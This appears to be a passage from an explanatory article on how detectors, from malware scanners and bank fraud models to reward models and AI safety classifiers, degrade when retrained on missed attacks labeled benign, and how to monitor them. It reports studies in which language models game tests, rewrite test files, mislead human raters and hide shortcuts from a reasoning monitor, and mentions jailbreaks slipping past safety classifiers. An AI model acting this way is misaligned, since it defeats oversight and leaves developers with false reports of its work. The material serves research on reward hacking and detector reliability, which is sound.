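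Self-labeling works better when malware changes gradually, because most new malware still falls on the correct side of the boundary between malicious and harmless apps. Most pseudo-labels are therefore right, and the boundary can follow the changes. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset that slowly rotates. A fixed classifier ends up misclassifying most cases, while one that retrains on its own labels keeps up. But an attacker who tests malware against a scanner can get it across the boundary in one step, and the scanner may then confidently label it harmless.

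Alam and colleagues also found that as malware changes, scanners' confidence falls mainly for malware samples. A scanner that keeps only labels above a fixed confidence threshold will therefore tend to keep benign labels and discard malware labels. Their method, ADAPT, sets a separate, adjustable threshold for each class. Every month it combines the original, correctly labeled data with new pseudo-labels. Last month's false labels aren't carried over into the training set, though they may still affect the model that produces the new pseudo-labels. ADAPT outperformed competing self-labeling methods on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF malware.

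Other recent methods limit how much a scanner relies on itself. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated rounds of self-training because errors can spread quickly when malware changes a lot. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), analysts label a small selection of new apps, engineers update the scanner, and the scanner then labels only the remaining apps it is confident about. *MORPH* also found that including some true labels reduces self-poisoning.

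A common approach is to send analysts the apps about which the scanner is least certain. This finds malware that the scanner partly recognizes, but if an app fools the scanner completely, the scanner classifies it as harmless with high certainty and the app won't reach an analyst. The scanner may then add it to the training data as benign. Pseudo-labels are safer if a later analysis checks and replaces all of them, as the sandbox did in Botacin and Gomes's experiment.

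### Retraining on correctly labeled evasive malware

Retraining on correct labels can work very well for a while. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) collected 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, and recorded which of 160 system functions each one calls. Their attack, MalGAN, trains a neural network to add unnecessary calls to malware until a scanner classifies it as harmless. The network never removes calls, since that might break the malware.

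A random forest scanner caught 95% of the original malware in the test set but only 0.2% of the altered versions. Hu and Tan then retrained it on altered malware with the correct labels, and it caught all of it. When they retrained the attack against the retrained scanner, detection fell to zero after a single pass through the training data. They repeated this exchange ten times and got the same result each time.

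*Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) reports a similar test with 20,000 programs and five kinds of scanner, comparing a newer attack with MalGAN. The table shows the share of altered malware that each scanner caught.

| Scanner | After retraining on correct labels | After the newer attack adapts | After MalGAN adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 0.9% | 37% |
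| AdaBoost | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Gradient boosting | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Nearest neighbors | 100% | 15% | 87% |

MalGAN was much less effective in Hoang and colleagues' study than in Hu and Tan's original 2017 study, perhaps because Hoang and colleagues trained it for only 20 passes at first and five more after the scanners changed, while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100. Attackers may therefore recover less fully than the 2017 result suggests, and how much they recover depends on both the attack and the scanner.

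Neither study reports how many harmless programs the retrained scanners flagged, so the 100% detection rate may have come with many false alarms. Both also altered lists of function calls without showing that the resulting malware would run. Neither tested retraining on labels supplied by the scanner itself. Hu and Tan's random forest would have labeled 99.8% of the altered malware as harmless, so retraining on its own verdicts would have taught it to keep missing those programs.

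Correct labels help for a period that depends on how quickly each side can respond. Hu and Tan point out that a scanner's maker needs time to collect and label new malware, whereas the attacker can retrain quickly. If the maker takes 30 days and the attacker takes one, the scanner catches the altered malware on only one day in 31. This assumes that the attacker can get each new version of the scanner and test malware on it freely, which is realistic for antivirus software that anyone can install. A thief usually has no copy of a bank's fraud model and risks a frozen account with every test transfer, so correct labels should protect a bank for longer.

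## Reward models and safety classifiers trained on unflagged outputs

A malware author can test new versions on a copy of the scanner. Training a language model with a reward model includes the same kind of testing. The language model writes many thousands of answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the standard method into three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on good answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. In one of the survey's examples, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that this may be out of date, and the person prefers the second answer. Engineers then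 fit the reward model so that preferred answers get higher scores. Under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

so a lead of two points means an 88% chance. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

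### The loop inside language-model training

Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers that cite many sources, because the people who compared answers preferred them. During training, the language model starts to cite articles that don't exist. The reward model can't look them up, so these answers score well. Nobody checks the citations, and engineers keep the answers as good examples for the next round of training.

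| Payment fraud | Training with a reward model |
|---|---|
| A theft that resembles the customer's own payments | A bad answer with features the reward model overrates |
| A fraud score below the bank's threshold | A higher score than other answers to the same prompt |
| Listed as legitimate because nobody complained | Kept as a good example because nobody objected |
| A customer reports the theft | A rater, a test or a user exposes the fault |
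| The next fraud model learns from it | The next reward model, the next language model, or both learn from it |

Such answers commonly get back into training in two ways. The first is rejection sampling, described in the RLHF Book, an online textbook, in which engineers generate new answers, use the reward model to pick the best, and fine-tune the language model on those. The second is through new comparisons. The RLHF Book reports that many developers assume the best comparisons use answers from a recent version of the same language model. The next reward model then learns from whatever the current language model tends to write.

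In the last row of the table, the loop could do more harm than it does in a bank. A fraud labeled "legitimate" weakens the bank's detector but doesn't make the thief more skillful. If engineers use an answer with invented citations as a preferred answer, though, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and if they use it for fine-tuning, the language model learns to write more of them.

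### An attacker that the developers can reset

The "attacker" here is a training procedure, and nobody has to intend harm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. If 12 plain answers score 0.8 and four with invented citations score 1.2, the average is 0.9, so training makes the four with invented citations more likely.

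An exploit only has to score better than the alternatives, whereas a thief has to get below a fixed threshold. Even a small advantage can add up over many rounds. Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 100,000 scored attempts, without the risk of a frozen account that a thief faces.

The developers also have advantages over a bank, because they control both the detector and the language model it checks. They can record every attempt, stop the training, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

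But during training, there is no customer to notice missing money. The outside discovery rate, c, is now the share of overrated bad answers that someone or something other than the reward model exposes before the next training round. It depends mostly on how carefully the developers look, and they may see little reason to look if the score they are trying to raise keeps rising.

### How training finds what the reward model overrates

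Baldo and colleagues tested this on two tasks: replying to counseling patients and writing short stories. The reward model for counseling was trained on psychologists' preferences. A separate benchmark for each task estimated how good the answers really were.

| Benchmark score | Best point | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
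| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With only the reward model, reward scores kept rising while benchmark scores rose and then fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. As Baldo and colleagues point out, one "Okay" does no harm, but it becomes a fault when most replies start that way.

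The penalties come from their method, Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for behavior that the reward model seems to overrate, and describes it. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list of descriptions, and each match subtracts half a point from the answer's score. An answer that scores 1.0 and matches two descriptions gets a reward of zero.

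The second and third models in effect raise c, because they judge answers separately from the reward model. The method can only react to behavior that has already appeared. For example, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty covered it.

The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the main counseling benchmark, so the grades might have reflected its own biases. But when another model, Kimi K3, graded the replies, the final scores were 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without, a slightly larger gap than under GLM 5.2's grading.

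A model can become more useful even as it learns to exploit its reward. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems where it could see some of the tests. Before reinforcement learning, 3.8% of its solutions gamed the tests, for example by returning the expected results without solving the problem. Afterwards, 56.9% did. The share of problems it solved on hidden tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%. A developer who looked only at the hidden tests would have seen an improvement and might have kept the outputs as training data.

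### Raters who miss more after training

The training that produces bad answers can also make them harder for people to recognize, so human raters, an obvious source of independent labels, may miss them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged whether an answer was correct, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
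|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, reward made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answering questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They accepted many more wrong answers as correct and, on the question task, were more often completely certain about them. A language model trained on the true reward, instead of an imperfect one, misled people much less often when it was wrong. The model therefore seems to learn to exploit people's weaknesses because of flaws in the reward.

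The group model of when errors persist treated c as fixed, but here c can fall during training. Suppose a type of bad answer is discovered only if raters catch at least 40% of cases. If they catch 50% at first and 35% after training, a problem that would have corrected itself now persists. Wen and colleagues' error rates can't be used directly as these catch rates, because they also include correct answers that evaluators rejected.

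When a rater is fooled, the label is wrong even though somebody checked, as with the bank's ruling on the forged delivery signature. The experiment measured the raters' mistakes but not what a new reward model would learn from them.

### A few exploits among the good examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a few exploits get into the fine-tuning data. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file for the solution and another with the program that tests it, and it can edit both. It can pass by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything.

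The test program is the detector in this experiment. Because the puzzles are simple arithmetic, the researchers could also check every solution against the original problem, which is rarely possible with open-ended answers.

They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept all 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits that nobody had asked for. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the whole set and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

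Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, several of the others did too, although they had hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. But Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

The researchers also removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78% of the puzzles. About 190 false labels among 15,599 had therefore been enough to make the model cheat almost always. The bank experiments lacked this kind of comparison.

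Those few examples had such a large effect because reinforcement learning amplified the behavior they showed. Training can't reward an exploit that the model never tries. The fine-tuning data made the first attempts more likely, and the flawed test then rewarded every success. The examples also seem to have taught a particular method. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat without fine-tuning changed the target instead.

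In a side test, the researchers varied the share of exploits in a set of 2,000 examples. They used three small models with about three billion parameters each.

| Model | Cheating rate with 5% exploits | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% | About 80% |

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that 5% is enough to start the behavior in most of these models. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-3B, whose 19% doesn't show that the examples taught it to cheat, because a version of the model had reached a cheating rate of about 60% in the main experiment without any fine-tuning. The removal test on Qwen2.5-7B is stronger evidence and involved a much smaller share of exploits.

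The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Agreement between the monitor and human judges was only moderate to substantial, so these figures are less certain than those for the puzzles.

Removing the examples worked better than trying to stop the cheating later. Strict instructions not to touch the tests suppressed the cheating, but the model also stopped solving puzzles. Penalizing detected cheating during training did preserve honest solving. Finding the exploits beforehand wouldn't have required checking every solution, since a random audit of 300 solutions would have turned up three or four exploits on average.

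This experiment covers only part of the loop. It shows how a detector's misses can harm the next language model, but not how they affect the next detector, because the test program never learned from the exploits it had passed. The examples also came from a different, stronger model.

### When the reward model gets independent labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the detector, in this case a reward model, in each of four rounds. Each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reference model, standing in for human raters, chose the better answer in each pair. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

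After the first round, a language model that had moved far from its starting point scored high on the reward model but poorly on the reference model. This gap, called over-optimization, shrank in later rounds. The improvements leveled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

The loop weakens here because the reference model labels every pair, so an answer can't become a good example just because the old reward model overrated it. In the group model, c is 1 for the sampled answers. The reference model's choices are also correct by definition, so they stay accurate as the language model improves. Human raters like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment might help much less.

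Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best, possibly because old examples stop old exploits from returning, as past frauds do in a bank's training data. But a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest round alone, so the larger amount of data probably mattered more.

It also helped to restart the language model from its original fine-tuned version in every round. A model that instead continued from its latest version over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Better labels for the reward model may therefore not be enough to repair a language model that has already learned to exploit it. All these models were small (the main language model had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds could differ for larger ones.

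### Retraining on the exploits already found

If developers know which behaviors the reward model overrates, they can retrain it on examples of them. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the behaviors that Dynalize had found in counseling. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply showed none of the behaviors and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model.

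The language model's scores from the new reward model kept increasing, while its benchmark score again rose and then fell. Most of the exploits were new. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so their accuracy did not indicate which exploits each would reward.

The way the researchers chose preferred replies could have contributed. To make sure these replies were good, they took ones that the old reward model had scored in the top quarter. Suppose the language model had also learned to end replies with a compliment, and nobody had noticed that the reward model overrated this. Those replies would match nothing on the list and would score well, so many could become preferred examples, labelled benign by default.

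Baldo and colleagues see the result as evidence that a language model will find other weaknesses after developers correct the known ones, rather than as a consequence of faulty labels. Both explanations fit the result, and a further run in which psychologists chose the preferred replies could help distinguish them.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained a reward model on discovered exploits, with better results. They first trained a language model, the "Hacker", to find answers that the reward model overrates. They compared retraining with their own method, which leaves the reward model unchanged and adds an "Auditor", a second classifier that looks for signs of exploitation. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

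| | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Original reward model with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

Retraining prevented about 73% of the increase in sycophancy but only 46% of the increase in gaming. The Auditor prevented 93% and 73%.

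The results of the two studies are compatible. Beigi and colleagues measured three behaviors they already knew about, and retraining reduced all of them, while Baldo and colleagues looked for new behaviors after retraining and found some. A developer who retrains on a list of known exploits should therefore expect those exploits to become less common, but shouldn't treat this as proof that the reward model is sound.

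The Auditor's advantage may come partly from how it got its labels. Its examples of genuine answers are ones that people preferred in the original comparisons and that passed a separate check of the facts or the task. Because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers were good, the researchers used one as an example of exploitation only if it outscored the answer people preferred and if the difference between the two, inside the reward model, looked unlike the usual difference between preferred and rejected answers.

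The Auditor then estimates the probability that each new answer is genuine, and the training procedure uses this estimate to reduce the reward. In the simplest setting, it multiplies the two, so an answer with a score of 2.0 and a 10% chance of being genuine receives a reward of 0.2. During the search for exploits, the Hacker also loses reward when the Auditor recognizes its answers, so the Auditor trains on well-disguised ones. The model trained with this method still gamed the reward at almost five times its rate before reinforcement learning.

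### More exploits without any false labels

False labels aren't the only possible cause of an increase in exploits. Reinforcement learning can select for answers that get past a detector even if the detector never changes and nobody stores the answers for later training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the selection pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during training and others less common.

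Google reported a clear case of selection in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

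Suppose two answers use the same shortcut, such as returning the expected result without doing the calculation. Only one answer's reasoning mentions the shortcut, so only that answer is penalized. Training then makes unmentioned shortcuts more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

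The 61% refers to words, not shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of only 28%. A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

Selection and false labels need different remedies. Correcting stored labels wouldn't have helped in Google's run, because the penalty itself created the pressure. The remedy was to stop applying the penalty to the reasoning. If engineers had also saved the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention as good examples, they would have needed to correct those labels too.

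### Safety classifiers and users who don't complain

Many AI developers also run safety classifiers, detectors that screen users' requests or the model's answers for harmful content, such as help with making a weapon. To retrain one, a team needs examples of harmless conversations. Traffic that the classifier didn't flag is a plentiful and realistic source, and nearly all of it is harmless. But it also includes every successful jailbreak, meaning every request whose wording got it past the safeguards.

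As with missed frauds, a few false labels can do damage where they cluster. Suppose the examples labeled safe include ten jailbreaks disguised as translation exercises and only ten innocent conversations that look similar. Half of that group is harmful, but the classifier learns that all of it is safe.

Outside reports are probably much rarer here than in payment fraud. A cardholder has a reason to complain about a theft, whereas somebody who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot usually asked for them and wants to keep the method working. For these attacks, c could be close to zero unless the developer searches for them. It should be higher when the user is the victim, as when hidden instructions on a web page make an AI agent send the user's files to a stranger.

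Developers have other sources of labels. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts, and safety testing by outsiders. If investigators ban an account for one harmful conversation, they can also review the account's earlier conversations. Outside testers can supply jailbreaks with known labels, though these may differ from the ones real attackers use. Neither source helps much with an attacker who never triggers an alert and uses a method that no tester has tried.

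Unlike a reward model's attackers, a safety classifier's attackers are people outside the company, so the developers can't reset them or see their failed attempts on other systems.

### The nearest example of the whole loop

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors passed from a reward into its models' outputs and then into the next model's training data. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but didn't find it especially alarming.

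A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the habit was much stronger. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, though these were only 2.5% of all responses. Goblins were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent in those responses as in the rest. In 76% of the datasets investigators checked, the reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality.

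OpenAI then searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality.

This is also a case of label delay. Users and employees complained, so c was well above zero, but the explanation came too late for the next model. The same delay of a few months would have mattered much more if the habit had involved made-up citations instead of goblins.

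OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the reused examples contributed, because the habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning and OpenAI doesn't report a version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples. OpenAI traces the habit into the next language model but doesn't mention a reward model that learned from it.

The experiments have the same gap. They show that training steers a model toward outputs the reward model overrates, that people miss more errors after this training, and that a small number of unflagged exploits can corrupt the next language model. None of them isolates the harm to the next reward model from training on its predecessor's misses, so none measures the whole loop.

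One change to Wolf and colleagues' set-up could test whether false labels do harm beyond what selection does alone. In each round, the reference model would label only a share c of the bad answers that the old reward model overrates, and the rest would keep the old reward model's labels. Researchers could run this with c at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and once more with a reward model that they never retrain. If the answers got worse at low values of c than they did with the fixed reward model, the false labels would be adding harm. Researchers could also see how large c has to be before retraining helps.

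## Telling whether the detector is getting worse

Researchers can hide true labels from a detector and use them later to count its mistakes. Someone running a detector has only the labels they receive, which can make a failing detector look steady. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 attacks in each of two rounds and retrains its detector in between.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 600 | 450 |
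| Attacks missed | 400 | 550 |
| Missed attacks that someone reported | 80 | 60 |
| Measured recall | 600/680 = 88% | 450/510 = 88% |
| True recall | 60% | 45% |

The detector missed 150 more attacks in round two, but measured recall stayed the same because the outside discovery rate, c, fell from 0.20 to 0.11. If R is true recall,

measured recall = R / (R + c × (1 − R))

so a lower c makes the detector look better. At c = 0, measured recall is 100% for any detector that catches at least one attack. If c had stayed at 0.20, people would have reported 110 of the 550 misses, and measured recall would have dropped to 80%. Even then, the bank would have measured a fall of 8 points instead of 15.

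The loop itself can lower c. When victims report one type of attack, the next version gets correct labels for it and may learn to catch it. The remaining misses are then mostly types that few people report. The bank's count of known frauds also drops, from 680 to 510, which a manager could easily mistake for a fall in crime.

### Why drift alarms stay silent

Drift alarms are programs that monitor a model and warn when something has changed. A well-known one is DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It tracks the share of cases the model gets wrong. After i cases with an error rate of p, the normal random variation in that rate is

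s = √(p × (1 − p) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by twice the stored s, and declares drift when the gap reaches three times the stored s. It then trains a new model on the cases since the warning, which for a bank are the cases with the fewest fraud reports so far.

Another common alarm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results. If the averages of the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change.

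Both alarms track errors, so they need the true label of each case. In Gama and colleagues' tests of DDM, the correct label followed each prediction immediately. When benign is the default label, a missed attack counts as a correct prediction, because the detector passed it and the database lists it as benign.

Suppose the bank in the example handles 100,000 payments a round and wrongly flags 500 genuine ones, which investigators then label correctly. The detector actually makes 900 errors in round one and 1,050 in round two. With true labels, DDM would normally declare drift before the end of round two. But the stored labels show 580 errors in round one and 560 in round two, which looks like a slight improvement, so neither alarm is likely to go off.

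If the labels are late, the alarm will be late too, and if they never arrive, it may never go off. *What Changed?* (2026) tested an alarm that took 1,300 cases to detect a change. It took 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

Other alarms need no labels because they compare only the inputs, such as payment amounts and times. Research cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms that these alarms miss new attacks that look like customers' normal payments.

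An alarm that does go off is also hard to interpret. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm shows at best that the two stretches of data the program compared look different. If the model improves when it is retrained after an alarm, this doesn't prove that the alarm was right, since frequent retraining often helps anyway. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) points out that most alarms show when something changed but not which kinds of case changed.

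### Filling in missing labels with estimates

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) separates late labels from those that will never arrive. For each case, it records whether the label's delay is over and whether anyone supplies a label. The label is available only if both are true. With fraud reports, nobody knows in advance whether anyone will supply one.

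Until a label arrives, the method uses an estimate based on the detector's score. Suppose 3% of payments with a certain score have turned out to be fraud. Each passed payment with that score then adds 0.03 to the count of misses and 0.97 to the count of correctly passed payments. If the label arrives, it replaces the estimate.

Prati and de Faria tested this on 284,807 real card payments and 148,517 records of network traffic, some of them attacks. They hid the labels of 90% of the flagged cases to simulate a system that had blocked those cases without checking them. The table shows how far each measure was from its true value, in percentage points, averaged over 15 runs.

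| Measure | Using available labels only | With estimates filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud: recall, no delay | −42.6 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud: recall, random delay | −41.6 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks: recall, no delay | −23.5 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks: precision, no delay | −0.1 | −8.9 |
| Network attacks: specificity, no delay | +3.6 | −7.4 |

(Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and specificity is the share of benign cases that the detector passes.)

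The estimates nearly removed the error in recall when labels arrived without delay. They removed only about two-thirds of it for card fraud with delayed labels, and they made precision and specificity worse for network attacks. They also increased the recall error from 0.3 points to 5.5 points in a simulation where every label eventually arrived but harmful cases took longer to confirm.

The estimates have to come from checked labels, because a detector's raw scores tend to confirm its own decisions. With raw scores on the card data, the method gave an F1 score of 0.95 for a detector whose true F1 was 0.01. The detector had flagged all the hidden cases, so it had already scored them as likely fraud.

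These tests assume that passed cases always get true labels and that only flagged cases lack them, which is the reverse of the missed-attack loop. If the bank in the example based its estimates on round one's stored labels, the estimates would total about 80 misses for a similar round instead of 400, and the "corrected" recall would again be 88%. The method needs true labels for at least some of the passed cases, including ones that nobody reported.

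The second part of the framework prevents false alarms about the detector getting worse when the share of fraud changes. Suppose a detector catches 60% of frauds and flags 0.5% of genuine payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, its precision is 55%. If that share halves, precision drops to 38%, although the detector is as good as before. Recall and specificity don't depend on the share of fraud in this way, so Prati and de Faria monitor those two. They update recall only when a harmful case arrives and specificity only when a benign one does, then compare both with a reference period.

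In simulations, the new monitor was set to raise a false alarm in about 5% of runs. A fall in the share of harmful cases barely changed that rate, but it raised DDM's false alarm rate by up to 70 percentage points when the detector was better at recognizing harmful cases than benign ones. The new monitor detected a 20-point drop in specificity 86% of the time, but an equal drop in recall only 53% of the time. With about 25 harmful cases after the change, it detected the drop in recall in just 19% of runs.

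The monitor did well on real data that the researchers had shuffled. When they kept the data in the original order and introduced no change, it still went off in 68% to 99% of runs on electricity prices and flight delays. This was mainly because those data already drift. A bank could use the monitor to avoid mistaking a change in the amount of fraud for a worse detector. But if the bank calculates recall from reported frauds, the monitor will also miss the decline from 60% to 45%.

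### Old and new versions on a trusted set

A trusted set avoids the problem because its labels don't depend on the detector. Engineers keep the set out of training and score it with the old and new versions of the detector. They set each version's threshold so that both flag the same share of the set's benign cases, then list the attacks that only one version catches.

The list is more useful than the two totals. If the old version catches 160 of 200 attacks and the new one catches 150, the new version may have lost 10 attacks and gained none, or lost 60 and gained 50. A small difference may also be due to chance. If the new version lost 15 attacks and gained 5, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

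Detectors normally lose some known malware when they are updated, even without the feedback loop. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated malware scanners every three months and compared each version with the one before. On 75,000 apps, a small neural network stopped detecting an average of 3.2% of the known malware per update when it trained only on the newest apps, and 1.2% when it trained on all past apps too. A simpler linear model trained only on the newest apps lost about 6%. The labels came from other antivirus scanners, so the scanners' own missed attacks did not cause these losses.

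Updating a language model can also turn some right answers wrong, even when the model improves overall. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that predicts which answers will become wrong. A team that updates a reward model or safety classifier therefore has to test it on labeled cases to find out which ones it used to get right and now gets wrong.

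A change in attackers' behavior can't alter a trusted set, because both versions score the same stored cases. It can still have an indirect effect, if the new version has learned to catch newer attacks at the expense of older ones. Two further checks can help to tell this apart from false benign labels:

- Compare the types of attack that the new version lost. False labels should mostly affect types with a low c, whereas a model that is forgetting old attacks should lose old types even if victims reported them reliably.
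- Find the training cases labeled benign that most resemble the lost attacks, and have investigators check 50 of them. If 20 turn out to be fraud, false labels are a likely cause. If all 50 are genuine, the cause is probably something else, though the investigators may also have been fooled.

A good result means only that the new version still catches the kinds of attack in the set. It is little evidence that the detector can catch a method that thieves invented last month, so the bank has to keep adding recent attacks with independently established labels.

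### Replaying known attacks

To replay an attack, a tester repeats a known method against the current version of the detector and varies the details. For the stolen-password transfers in the opening example, the tester could send test payments of €500, €600 and so on to a new recipient, and note the lowest amount the detector flags. If that amount rises from €1,500 before retraining to €1,900 afterwards, the new version lets larger thefts through.

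Exact copies of old attacks are a poor test because the model may have learned them from its training data. Many antivirus products also use signatures, which can catch exact copies of known malware even when the model misses them. Ghiani and colleagues note that signatures can fail after slight changes to the malware. The tester should therefore use new variants and record the model's score separately from the verdicts of any fixed rules.

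Replays are a realistic test because fraudsters, according to Tax and colleagues, occasionally retry old attacks to check whether a company still catches them. The researchers also describe tests that a new model has to pass before release, like the automatic tests programmers run on new code. For payment data, people still have to write such tests by hand.

The timing of a change can help explain it, because false labels take effect only when a new version of the detector goes live. If a replay that the detector used to catch starts getting through between releases, the likelier causes are a changed rule, a fault in the data feeding the model, or a customer profile that now includes missed frauds. If it starts getting through on the release date, the cause may be false labels, or genuine customers may have started making similar payments, in which case a lower score may be correct.

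A replay keeps the attack method fixed, so new behavior by thieves can't directly cause a worse result. But it covers only methods the tester knows about.

### Disagreement between versions

In shadow mode, a model scores live cases without affecting any decisions. Tax and colleagues describe this as a way to test a new model before release, but a bank can also leave the old version running in shadow mode after replacing it. The bank can then count the payments on which the two versions disagree, without waiting for labels.

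Suppose the new version passes 400 payments that the old one would have flagged. To estimate how many such disagreements arise from chance in training, the bank's engineers train a second copy of the new version on the same data from a different random starting point. If one copy passes only 150 payments that the other flags, chance alone probably doesn't explain the 400.

The count doesn't show which version is right, because the 400 payments that only the old version flags may all be false alarms. Investigators therefore check 100 of them, chosen at random, and find 30 frauds, which suggests about 120 in total. If they find only 60 frauds among the payments that only the new version flags, the update has lost about twice as many frauds as it gained.

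Even this result may exaggerate the new version's weakness. Thieves who test the bank's defenses choose payments that the new version passes, and they no longer have a reason to evade the old one. The old version could therefore do better on this month's attacks even if it was just as easy to fool when it was in use. Attacks from before the release date don't have this bias, so a poor result on live traffic is stronger evidence of false labels if the new version has the same losses on the trusted set.

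If false labels had already affected the old version, both versions will miss the same frauds, and the count of disagreements between them will look normal. It is therefore worth keeping a version from well before the suspected problem began.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, an alarm based on disagreement between models. Under certain assumptions, it raises few false alarms when the data changes harmlessly. However, its success at detecting harmful changes varied noticeably between runs. It also monitors only changes in the incoming data, not errors in the training labels.

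### Late reports by score band

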